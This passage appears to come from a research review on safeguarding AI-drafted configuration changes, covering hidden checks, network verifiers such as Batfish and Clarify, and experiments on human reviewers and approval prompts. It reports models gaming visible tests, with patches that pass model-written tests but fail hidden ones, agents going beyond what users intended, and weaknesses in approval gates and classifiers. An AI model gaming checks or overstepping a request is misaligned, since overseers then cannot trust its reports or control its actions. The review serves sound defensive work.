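Both percentages also include sequences that had no second version to compare. The range per repair step is 5.2% to 24.8%. Steps that broke something changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the other steps. An automatic classification attributed most of the breakages to the model reorganising resources. By the broader count, 36.6% of the broken checks passed again later, usually in the next round.

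A pipeline should therefore rerun every check after each repair, including those the draft had already passed, and keep earlier versions in case a later one is worse. Agyekum and Santos also suggest telling the model which checks already pass, which current feedback loops don't do. They point out that earlier studies missed this kind of damage because they reported the best result so far, which can never fall.

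Deployment errors may justify more attempts than scanner findings do, since IaCGen's success rate was still rising well after the fifth attempt. One likely reason is that a scanner lists all its findings at once, whereas a failed deployment may reveal only the first problem. Another is that IaCGen gave the model full error messages only in the later rounds. A retry is worth making when the error message contains new information.

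### Checks withheld from the model

A check that played no part in the feedback can show whether a repair is real. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used such checks on program code in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, which covered 449 reported problems in Python projects. For each problem, a model wrote a patch and a test based on the problem report. The researchers kept hidden the tests that the project's own developers had written.

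With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the model-written test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The other 220 went into a repair loop of up to 15 rounds, in which the model could see the test and revise either the patch or the test. Only 22 passed after repair, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 patches that passed after repair failed the hidden tests.

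Feedback may not explain the whole difference between 22% and 64%. The patches that entered the loop had failed at first, so their problems were probably harder, and some of the model-written tests may have been wrong. Whatever the cause, a pass after several attempts was much weaker evidence in this experiment than a pass at the first attempt. If configuration behaves similarly, the approver should see how many attempts a candidate needed, and engineers who audit accepted candidates should sample the retried ones separately.

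Vaguer feedback did not solve the problem. When Claude learned only whether the test had passed, without the test or other supporting information, 14 patches passed and 8 of them failed the hidden tests. Asking a model to ignore tests it can see also helps little, so withholding a check requires denying the model access to it. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models that could see all the tests for a set of programming tasks passed 213 to 230 tests that they had failed without seeing them. When instructed not to use the tests, they still gained 211 to 227.

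Scanners can create the same problem in program code. Agyekum and Santos cite work by Chen and colleagues in which gating repeated revisions with a security scanner raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

For configuration, a withheld check should test the effect of a setting where possible. For a broad permission, Checkov could supply the feedback while a withheld test in the sandbox tries to open a store that the program should not be able to reach. For the unencrypted disks, the test could create a server and query the cloud provider for its disk's encryption status. A second scanner is easier to add but gives weaker evidence, because its rules may overlap with the first scanner's.

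The withheld check must also be fair, so it should cover only what the request or the company's written rules already require. Some rules in Jouini's benchmark were unfair because they required names the requests had never mentioned.

A candidate that fails the withheld check should go to an engineer. If the pipeline returns the error message to the model instead, the model can revise the candidate to pass that check too, and the pipeline will need another withheld check to judge the result.

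## Formal verification of network configuration and the operator's intent

A sandbox test of a firewall tries some connections and records which ones succeed. If the new rules allow a forbidden connection that the test never tries, the test misses the fault. A network verifier instead calculates what the configuration would do with every possible packet, so it can prove that a forbidden connection is impossible. Someone must first specify which connections are forbidden.

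### What a network verifier computes

The verifier Batfish began as a research project, and many large companies now use it to check network configurations before applying them. Its developers explain how it works in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose a company wants to keep contractors away from its payroll server. Batfish reads the configuration of every router and firewall and simulates how the routers would exchange routes to compute each router's forwarding table, which lists where it sends packets for each destination. Batfish then takes the set of all packets that could leave the contractors' network and follows it from device to device, keeping at each link only the packets that the tables and filters would let through. If no packets reach the payroll server, contractors cannot reach it. Otherwise,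 any packet that does is a counterexample that an engineer can examine.

A packet's addresses and port numbers alone allow 2⁹⁶ combinations, far too many to list, so Batfish stores each set of packets as a compact logical formula. On a laptop, it analysed a network of 2,735 devices and ran 100 reachability queries in about five minutes, which is fast enough to check changes before production.

A scanner looks for listed patterns in a file, whereas Batfish works out the combined effect of many files. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who was changing how a network connected to its internet provider and expected to edit two devices. After several rounds of testing with Batfish, the engineer found that ten devices needed edits.

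The proof holds for one state of the network, with particular links working and particular routes arriving from neighbouring networks. It also covers only how the network handles traffic. For example, Batfish could show who can reach the audit-log bucket, but not that the bucket deletes its logs after 36 days.

### Stating the property

A property can be ambiguous even when it sounds precise. "Finance laptops should reach the payroll servers" could mean that every laptop reaches every server, every laptop reaches at least one server, at least one laptop reaches every server, or at least one laptop reaches at least one server. Brown and colleagues found that such ambiguities confused engineers, and they replaced Batfish's general queries with narrower ones for particular tasks.

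Checking every packet can also produce false alarms. For example, a laptop could send packets with a forged source address. The network would be right to drop them, but the verifier would report that some of the laptop's traffic fails to arrive. Batfish now leaves out many such cases by default. When it finds a violation, it also shows a similar packet that gets through, so the engineer can see which detail causes the failure.

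The share of findings that are useful depends heavily on the property being checked. In early results that Fogel presented from two networks, operators confirmed all 43 violations of a rule that the network must not accept a packet on one path and drop it on another. For a rule about differences in reachability, they confirmed only 21 of 93. An engineer would have had to look at each of the other 72, though they were not necessarily false alarms.

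### A correct rule in the wrong place

A rule that exactly matches its description can still have the wrong effect when it is added to an existing list. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) presents Clarify, a prototype built to deal with this problem.

Their main example is a route map, an ordered list of rules for the routes that a router accepts from its neighbours or announces to them. The router applies the first rule that matches. In simplified form, the existing list is:

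```
1  deny    routes that passed through certain networks
2  deny    routes to certain addresses
3  permit  routes with preference 300
   deny    everything else
```

An engineer asks in plain English for a new rule. It should permit routes to a certain block of addresses if they carry the tag 300:3, and set their metric, a number used to compare paths, to 55. GPT-4 writes the rule and, separately, a short formal description of what the rule should do. The engineer reads the description, and Batfish checks that the rule matches it exactly. If the rule doesn't match, GPT-4 gets the error and tries again.

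It is essential for the engineer to read the description because the same model writes both it and the rule. If both contain the same misreading of the request, they will match and the proof will succeed. Checking a description of one rule is at least much easier than checking a whole configuration.

The proof does not establish where the new rule belongs in the list. At the top, the rule would permit a tagged route even if the route had passed through one of the networks in rule 1, but below rule 1 it would never apply to that route, because rule 1 would match it first. The request did not mention the existing rules, so even a better drafting model could not work out the right position from the request alone.

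### Choosing between two outcomes

Clarify uses Batfish to find a route that the router would treat differently depending on the new rule's position. In the example, it finds a tagged route that came through network 32. The engineer then chooses whether the router should permit the route and set its metric to 55, or deny it. Making this choice is easier than describing in advance how the new rule should interact with every existing rule.

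For longer lists, Mondal and colleagues propose a binary search. The tool picks out the existing rules that can match some of the same routes as the new one, and asks about the middle rule. If the engineer wants the new rule to take priority, it must go above the middle rule, and otherwise below. Each answer removes about half of the remaining positions. With n overlapping rules there are n + 1 possible positions, so the number of questions is at most:

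⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉

This gives two questions for three overlapping rules and seven for a hundred.

The method assumes that a single position for the new rule produces the behaviour the engineer wants. Suppose she wants the new rule to override rule 1 but not rule 2. No position achieves this, because a rule placed above rule 1 is also above rule 2. The search would begin with rule 2, and when she answered that the old rule should win, it would continue further down and never reach rule 1. She would answer every question correctly and still get the wrong behaviour. Asking her about every overlapping rule would reveal the conflict but take more questions.

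### How often rules overlap

Mondal and colleagues measured how often the order of rules could matter in real networks. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of 237 access lists (ordered lists of rules that allow or block packets) contained overlapping rules, and 48 of these had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists contained conflicting rules, which match the same packet but take different actions.

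Many of the campus conflicts were ordinary exceptions, such as a rule allowing two machines to communicate followed by a rule blocking everything else. Excluding cases where one rule falls entirely inside another lowers the share to about 18.6%. Order matters in the excluded cases too, but the correct order is usually obvious because a narrow exception placed below the general rule would have no effect.

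Route maps varied more, with overlaps in 140 of the cloud provider's 800 routing policies but only 2 of the campus's 169 route maps. These figures describe existing lists, so they show how often a new rule might raise a question about its position, not how often models or people misplace rules.

Mondal and colleagues call their test of Clarify a "toy demonstration". They built 14 route maps for three routers in an invented network, which took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on its first attempt. The prototype could insert a rule only at the top or bottom of a route map, so the test did not cover the binary search. No working network operators took part.

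Another approach is to ask the operator questions only when the model's output seems uncertain. In *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026) had a small Llama model write the same switch command several times and measured how much its answers differed. Commands were more likely to be wrong when the answers differed more, although the model was often overconfident. This method might miss the problem that Clarify addresses, because a model could write the same correct rule every time even when it is unclear where the rule should go.

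### Repairs checked against thousands of properties

Clarify verified one rule at a time, while *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) used Batfish to judge repairs to whole networks. Its benchmark, Cornetto, has 231 faulty networks, each with 20 to 754 routers and one to eight faults. The configurations average about 16,000 lines, and the faults affect less than 1% of those lines on average.

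The researchers generated a working configuration for each network and used Batfish to extract its properties, about 12,700 per network on average. A property might be that one router can reach a group of addresses, cannot reach it, or reaches it only through another particular router. They then introduced the faults and gave the model the network layout, the faulty configuration and a list of the broken properties. A repair counted as fully correct only if it restored every broken property without breaking another.

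These are the results for the four models with the most fully correct repairs. The first two columns are average shares of all violations, counting both the original ones and any that the repair introduced:

| Model | Violations fixed | New violations | Fully correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
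| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |

A gate that tested only whether the reported problem was fixed would miss the new violations. A verifier given the full list of properties would reject about three-quarters of the repairs from even the best of these models.

Newer models would probably do better. The models in this test had only one attempt, plus a retry if their answer was unreadable. Protogeros and colleagues recommend returning the verifier's findings to the model for further attempts but did not test this. A model revising its work against thousands of properties has less room for a false repair than one that only has to clear a single scanner finding.

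Cornetto also had a configuration known to be correct, which companies lack. A company could extract properties from its current network, but any existing fault would then become a requirement. Checking against those properties would also flag every deliberate change, and someone would have to say which differences were intended.

### Agents that test their own changes

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 480 tasks in small emulated networks that run real router software. An agent has up to 20 turns to read and change the configuration, run diagnostic commands and wait for the routers to respond. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves.

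DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, passing every test on 85.2% of the tasks. It signaled completion on 76.4% of the tasks, and about 96% of those configurations passed. Its other successes came from runs that reached the turn limit with a working configuration in place. The small model Qwen3 8B passed at most 9.4% of the tasks.

The gap between 85.2% here and 25.5% in Cornetto does not show how much testing helps, because the models, jobs and standards of success differed, and Cornetto's networks were much larger. NetConfArena derives its tests from the parts of the request, and tests for unwanted behaviour only if the request explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still announce routes it should keep private, or cut off part of the network that the task did not mention, so they plan to add formal verification.

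Some failures came from ignoring the request rather than from a lack of technical knowledge. In one task, the agent replaced the addresses it was given with its own addressing scheme, which was reasonable but did not match the specified network. A gate can catch this without a verifier by comparing the addresses in the candidate configuration with those in the request.

### Translation by a model, reasoning by a solver

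*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè, 2026) argues that language models should not be trusted to work out how a large network behaves, because long chains of reasoning accumulate errors and a large network's data do not fit in a model's prompt. Models are better at translation, so they should turn the network's records into logical rules and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that derives the consequences of those rules. Each translated rule can be tested separately against evidence.

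Hè's prototype, TypoNet, has one component that proposes rules and another that looks for counterexamples in data from the network. It built 128 rules for an emulated network of 515 devices, and a language model wrote all but seven of them. The rules agreed with 97.4% of the observations held back for testing, compared with 41% without the search for counterexamples. The search also caught 48 of 50 deliberately wrong rules. Once the rules were in place, the solver answered each of four sample questions, such as what would fail if a link went down, in 34 milliseconds or less.

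Cornetto supports part of the argument, because the models' repairs got worse as the configurations grew. But at the sizes tested, most of the leading models did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files. NetConfArena shows that a strong model can configure a small network quite reliably if it can observe the effects of its changes. The case for keeping models out of the reasoning is therefore strongest for large networks and for questions about every possible packet, which no series of diagnostic commands can answer.

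TypoNet's own results also suggest that models can do some of the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to find the faulty devices in a network and was scored from 0 to 1, with penalties for devices it missed or wrongly flagged. It scored 0.672 alone, 0.710 with TypoNet's rules as plain text, and 0.757 when it could query the solver. Nearly half of the improvement thus came from giving the model the rules as text.

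The claim that models are good at translation is the weaker part of the argument. The translated rules were unreliable before testing, as the 41% figure shows, and the agent that invented its own addresses in NetConfArena failed at a simple form of translation. In Clarify, the translation was correct every time, but the request left out where the rule should go, which a solver cannot supply either.

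### Errors in the verifier

A network verifier proves properties of its model of the network, which may differ from how the real network behaves. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann et al., 2021) generated configurations automatically and compared the results of three analysis tools, including Batfish, with those of real router software. It found 62 bugs, 59 of which the tools' developers confirmed. Most of the bugs caused a tool to give a wrong answer without any error message.

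In one example, a network must isolate a zone containing critical infrastructure from all other zones. One border router lacks the necessary filter but still has an old, unrelated routing command. Batfish wrongly predicted that this command would make the router discard the traffic, so it reported that the critical zone was isolated when traffic could still reach it. A gate that relied on this result would have accepted an apparent proof of isolation and passed a serious security fault.

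This bug may no longer exist, but its cause is hard to eliminate. Brown and colleagues found that most such errors come from router behaviour that manufacturers do not document, such as how a router handles a reference to an undefined list of rules. They now compare Batfish with real router software every day, which has made errors much rarer without ruling them out.

Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, propose running the real router software in an emulator and analysing the forwarding tables it produces. This avoids errors in a handwritten model of the routers, but each run covers only one combination of working links and incoming routes. Some other verifiers can cover every combination at once, but only for the features their models include.

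AI agents can now extend those models. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026), agents added three missing features to a small verifier for $19 to $42 per run, correcting their work whenever it disagreed with a reference system. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code, no run reached full agreement on any of the features. Every run with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 reached full agreement, on 544 to 648 tests for two of the features and nearly 600 for the third. But the reference system for those two features was Batfish, so the agents could have copied any Batfish error that the tests touched.

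A company can reduce the risk by running a verifier on every candidate configuration and an emulator on the most important ones. If the two tools give different results, an engineer should find out why before approving the change.

### What the person still has to decide

The most reusable properties are prohibitions that apply to every request, such as "contractors must never reach the payroll server". People write them once, and the verifier can test every candidate configuration against them, including those drafted without reference to the rule. This catches side effects that a model could introduce and an approver could miss in a long file.

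The request needs its own properties for the verifier to check. If the finance team asks for access to the payroll server, the obvious property is that finance laptops can reach it. A candidate configuration that opened the server to the whole company would satisfy that property, and the verifier would correctly report success. A proof does not solve this specification problem, so the person stating the intent also has to say who should not gain access and whether the connection must survive a link failure.

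A verifier can help catch requirements people forgot to state by comparing the network before and after the change. For the payroll request, it could report that finance and 40 other departments gained access. An approver can notice the extra access without having predicted it, though whether they do depends partly on how the tool presents the list. Someone who knows the company then has to decide which of those departments should have access.

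## Experiments on human reviewers

Researchers measure how well people review work by planting faults in it and counting how many the reviewers find. The following experiments used program code, or the answers and commands of AI agents, so applying their results to configuration is an extrapolation. Configuration may be harder to review than code because some of its effects are delayed. A programmer can run a suspicious function and look at the result, but an approver cannot wait until day 36 to see a storage bucket delete its logs. However, a short list of settings is easier to compare with a request than a page of code is.

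### How many faults reviewers find

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 experienced developers to review small programs containing a total of 48 planted issues. Most of the issues were weaknesses in structure or documentation, but some were bugs, such as a routine that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions. Each came with an assertion, which is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Older OpenAI models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. The task resembles reviewing a policy rule that a model has drafted.

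In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent to write short functions. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault but passed the automated checks. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly after searching the web. Half of the answers were wrong.

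Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

| Experiment | Material reviewed | Faults caught | Sound work rejected |
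|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Small programs | 50% (median) | Not reported |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions | 49% | 26% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its checks | 39% (28 of 71) | Not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers found on the web | 54% (13 of 24) | 8% (2 of 24) |
| Anthropic | Commands | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) | Not reported |

The rates for Tufano and Grunde-McLaughlin are for people working without the extra help that the researchers also tested. The counts for Grunde-McLaughlin are derived from the averages in the paper. Dissanayake counted a fault only if the participant also fixed it.

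Anthropic's testers did far worse than the others, probably because the dangerous command came up while they were doing other work. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. In the other experiments, the task explicitly included judging the work, and people still missed about half the faults or more.

Reviewers raise false alarms too. If 100 of 1,000 model-written rules were wrong, reviewers who performed like Kaufman's programmers would reject 49 of the wrong rules and 234 of the right ones, so more than four out of five rejections would be mistaken. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer rules if they knew that faults were rare, but they would then miss more faults.

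Such percentages vary with the task and the person's skill. In Dissanayake's experiment, the share of people who fixed the fault ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Why reviewers miss faults

In 65 of the 71 cases, Dissanayake's participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra effort could not have exposed the fault. In 23 cases they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its work in general terms. In 40 they examined a specific risk in the task, and 35 of those efforts produced evidence of the fault. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the fault in 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways.

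In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but a person has to suspect a problem with refunds before thinking of that test. Similarly, an approver who confirms that the plan for the audit-log bucket mentions encryption has still not checked the retention period.

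The programmers in Kaufman's study often compared an assertion with the function's description clause by clause. This method catches clauses that are missing or plainly different, but it fails when every phrase has a counterpart and the logic is wrong. For example, one function returned the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. A wrong assertion looked right because it included membership in both lists, sorting and single occurrences, but it would have rejected a correct result whenever the first list contained a common element twice.

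Reviewers also had little idea when they had failed. Dissanayake's participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained. Kaufman's programmers were about as confident when judging wrong assertions as when judging right ones. Asking approvers how sure they are therefore does little to improve a gate.

Time spent was a better indicator. Dissanayake's participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But fixing a fault itself takes time, so a minimum review time might only make people wait longer before clicking.

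### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. In complacency, a closely related problem, people stop watching a machine that usually works. Psychologists studied both long before language models. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains both as problems of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training does not remove them.

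An engineer who approves changes between other duties works under these conditions. According to a lecture hosted by NASA, the more a system automates, the more it helps while it works, but the worse people cope when it fails. The lecture's proposed remedy is transparency, meaning people should be able to see what the automation is doing.

Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4) to start from. The review identified 42% of the planted issues on average, while developers working alone found a median of 50%. If developers and ChatGPT had missed issues independently, developers given the review should have reported roughly 71%. They reported 50%, the same as those working alone.

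This seems to be because the machine's review steered the developers' attention. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the group that worked without a machine's review. When the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted issue and presented it as machine-made, most developers reported all of them. Starting from a machine's list therefore works well only if the list is complete. Neither kind of review saved time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. A scanner's report could likewise steer someone approving configuration towards its findings and away from anything the scanner has no rule for.

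However, people sometimes prefer human work to a machine's. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 125 participants, 111 of them master's students, chose between patches for security flaws. Some switched to the human-written patch, regardless of technical merit, when they learned that a language model had written their first choice.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to test the effect of such a label. Participants reviewed code that people had written before AI coding tools were common, with faults added by the researchers. Some participants saw certain sections labelled as generated by a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same sections without the label. The label led participants to spend more time but not to scrutinise the code differently.

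GitHub records on infrastructure files are consistent with some distrust of this kind. Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 86.6% of the changes that GitHub's agent Copilot had helped write when a developer submitted them, but 70.3% when the agent submitted them itself. For Claude, the two rates were almost equal, at 88.3% and 89.8%. Copilot's gap may also arise because developers improve or discard weak drafts before submitting them.

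### The effect of a green check mark

An approver usually sees a label saying that all automated checks have passed. To find out whether the label makes people less careful, researchers would have to show the same faults to two groups, one with the label and one without. None of the experiments above did this, but two provide indirect evidence.

Every fault in Dissanayake's 71 cases came with passing checks. One participant said that after the tests and the checks had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But people relied on the required checks alone in only six cases. If marking the checks as passed did harm, it was probably more by making a superficial look seem sufficient than by stopping people from looking.

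In other tasks, the agent's code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem, which participants readily identified. These tasks do not isolate the effect of the label because the comment revealed the fault. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may therefore have been enough to make them less careful. This effect is worth testing in a larger experiment but is not established, because only six people contributed to the second figure and visible failures made no difference to the average rate over all later tasks.

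Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the requirements of the request. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown, or a red cross if the answer contradicted it. The marks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a false claim of success received a green check mark.

With this display, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, the same number as without it. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they no longer rejected any correct answers. But their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale. The researchers suspect the green marks caused this increase, although the display also added highlights, links and a list of assumptions. On this evidence, green marks are more likely to make people overconfident than to make them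 miss more faults. Overconfidence could matter in a gate, because an approver who feels sure might not ask a colleague.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should state what a passing check establishes and which requirements remain untested. For the audit bucket, "all checks passed" could become "fields valid, encryption on, public access off, retention period not compared with the request". Their experiment didn't show participants such a message, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

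### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's August 2026 figure is 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

A high approval rate alone does not show that a reviewer is careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% has rejected 30 prompts, which might include all 10 dangerous commands or none. As with pass rates, researchers need cases with known answers to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

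A low approval rate is just as ambiguous. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may be reading plans more carefully than commands, as Anthropic suggests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may have thought of a better approach.

The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as approvals accumulate. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop might partly reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions, but it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

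Many users also avoid approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An organisation can prevent this in a production gate by enforcing approval on a server that users do not control, but it cannot force users to read what they approve.

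Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 78.9% of human changes to infrastructure files, 76.3% of changes from agents that worked openly, and 87.4% of changes with hidden agent involvement, which showed only in the record of individual edits. Projects that use hidden agents also accept more changes from people, which helps explain the last figure. Within the same project, the merge rate for changes with hidden agent involvement was 4.0 percentage points below that for human changes, and the rate for changes from open agents was 10.4 points below.

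These differences do not show that reviewers caught more faults in the agents' work. For more than half of the agents' unmerged changes, the record contains no reason. Maintainers rarely rejected changes explicitly, and some changes had only been replaced by newer ones.

Barrak and colleagues looked for signs of waste or poor organisation, such as oversized servers or a single file that defines everything, but did not count faults that reviewers missed. They compared 2,645 pairs of Terraform changes, one by an agent and one by a person in the same project. Such signs appeared in 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the human ones. In the pairs where the project merged both changes, the rates were 8.9% and 8.8%. Review apparently filtered out few of these problems from either group, although some may have been sensible choices in context.

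### Ways to help reviewers find more

Making changes smaller is an obvious way to try to help reviewers, because agents propose large ones. The median infrastructure change was 247 lines for open agents and 302 with hidden agent involvement, compared with 71 for people. Tufano's results weakly suggest that length matters. The odds that a developer found a given issue were about one-eighth as high in a text-handling project of 426 to 509 lines as in a maze generator of 75 to 164 lines. The two projects also differed in content and in the kinds of issue planted, so length may explain only part of the gap. Splitting a configuration change can also hide a fault that lies in the combination of its parts. For example, two permissions that look harmless in separate proposals may together give a program more access than anyone intended.

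A checklist or summary saves time but does not reliably improve detection. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people tried three summaries of an agent's work. They caught 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the steps had seemed reasonable. However, each summary came with different questions, and the list's advantage disappeared in the later study, where the researchers balanced the questions. In that study, people who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the list, instead of 271.

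Listing assumptions may still help with choices that the model can identify, such as which region to store data in. It would not help with the audit bucket, because a model that drops a digit by accident would not list the new number as an assumption. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, and a model's own lists might be less complete.

Kaufman and colleagues also attached plain-language comments to some of the assertions, but these did not improve accuracy overall. People judged assertions less accurately with poor comments than with exact ones, yet they were more confident with poor comments than with none. This is another reason to have an ordinary program, rather than the drafting model, write the summary an approver sees.

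Concrete examples of changed behaviour look more promising. When Dissanayake's participants had produced a result that exposed the fault, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases; in the other five, they accepted the code with the evidence on the screen. Most reviews failed because participants did not produce such a result, and a tool could do that step for approvers. Clarify does this by showing an engineer a route that two versions of a configuration would treat differently. People who are given an example might recognise the fault less often, however, since those who think of the right test already suspect what is wrong.

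Another idea is to make reviewers answer a question before they can approve. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to predict what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

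People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who made predictions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that was asked no questions. Participants, however, considered the prediction more helpful.

Even the result for assumptions is doubtful. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that identified assumptions was less accurate than the group without questions. The adjusted analysis also reverses the raw results for task difficulty, with tasks that contain errors becoming easier to judge than tasks without them. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in that analysis. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment gives no good reason to add either question to an approval form.

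Feedback on missed faults may help more. Dissanayake's participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Familiarity with the tasks may account for some of the improvement. An organisation could do the same by occasionally placing a known faulty candidate, blocked from deployment, in the approval queue and telling approvers afterwards what they missed. It could also use the results to measure its own detection rate.

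Tufano and colleagues propose, but did not test, withholding the machine's review until the reviewer has submitted comments, so that it cannot steer the reviewer's attention. In a gate, the approver could compare the plan with the request before opening the scanner's report.

### Approval as a formality and as a safeguard

Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence against human approval. The company's classifier, a separate AI model that evaluates each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. Testers stopped six of the 116 it let through. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have meant interrupting everyone.

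Reviewers' workload is also growing. In Barrak and colleagues' collection, the number of proposed infrastructure changes almost tripled between January 2025 and May 2026, from about 12,700 a month to 35,400. If the number of approvers does not grow as fast, they will have less time for each change. Approvers may also lack the knowledge to judge what they approve. One of Dissanayake's participants accepted code after understanding its expected output but not everything about how it worked, and making that person formally responsible for the code does not make it safer.

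But the paid testers lacked knowledge of the system, which is the main thing an approver can contribute. They worked in an artificial environment, on a project that was not theirs, and no real system was at risk. An engineer who knows that a database holds live customer records has a better chance of noticing a command that deletes it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the classifier, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

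The classifier's failures show where a person's knowledge matters. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not necessarily permit the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. The person who made the request knows what it was meant to cover. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action.

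People may also decide what they want only when they see a result. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Three participants noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day, and they differed on whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. No automated check could have chosen among these, because the request did not mention that prices varied.

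Accountability also supports human approval, under certain conditions. Approvers who will have to answer for an outage have a reason to ask awkward questions, and if they have the authority to reject the change, they can insist on answers. But neither accountability nor authority helps if the approver has only two minutes to read 300 unfamiliar lines.

An approver is therefore better able to decide whether anyone wants a change than to find one wrong number in a long file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing finished output, and that they should oversee the agent while it works. For configuration, the requester could confirm a short statement of the intended effects before the model drafts anything. The program that compares the plan with the request could then use that statement and send the approver only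 the differences.

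## Operating records and surveys of checks and approvals

Experiments with planted faults can measure a catch rate because the researchers know where every fault is. A company's records cover real changes made under real working conditions, but they include only the faults that someone eventually noticed. Almost all the records below concern configuration or code written by people or ordinary programs, not by drafting models.

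### Facebook's safeguards in 2015

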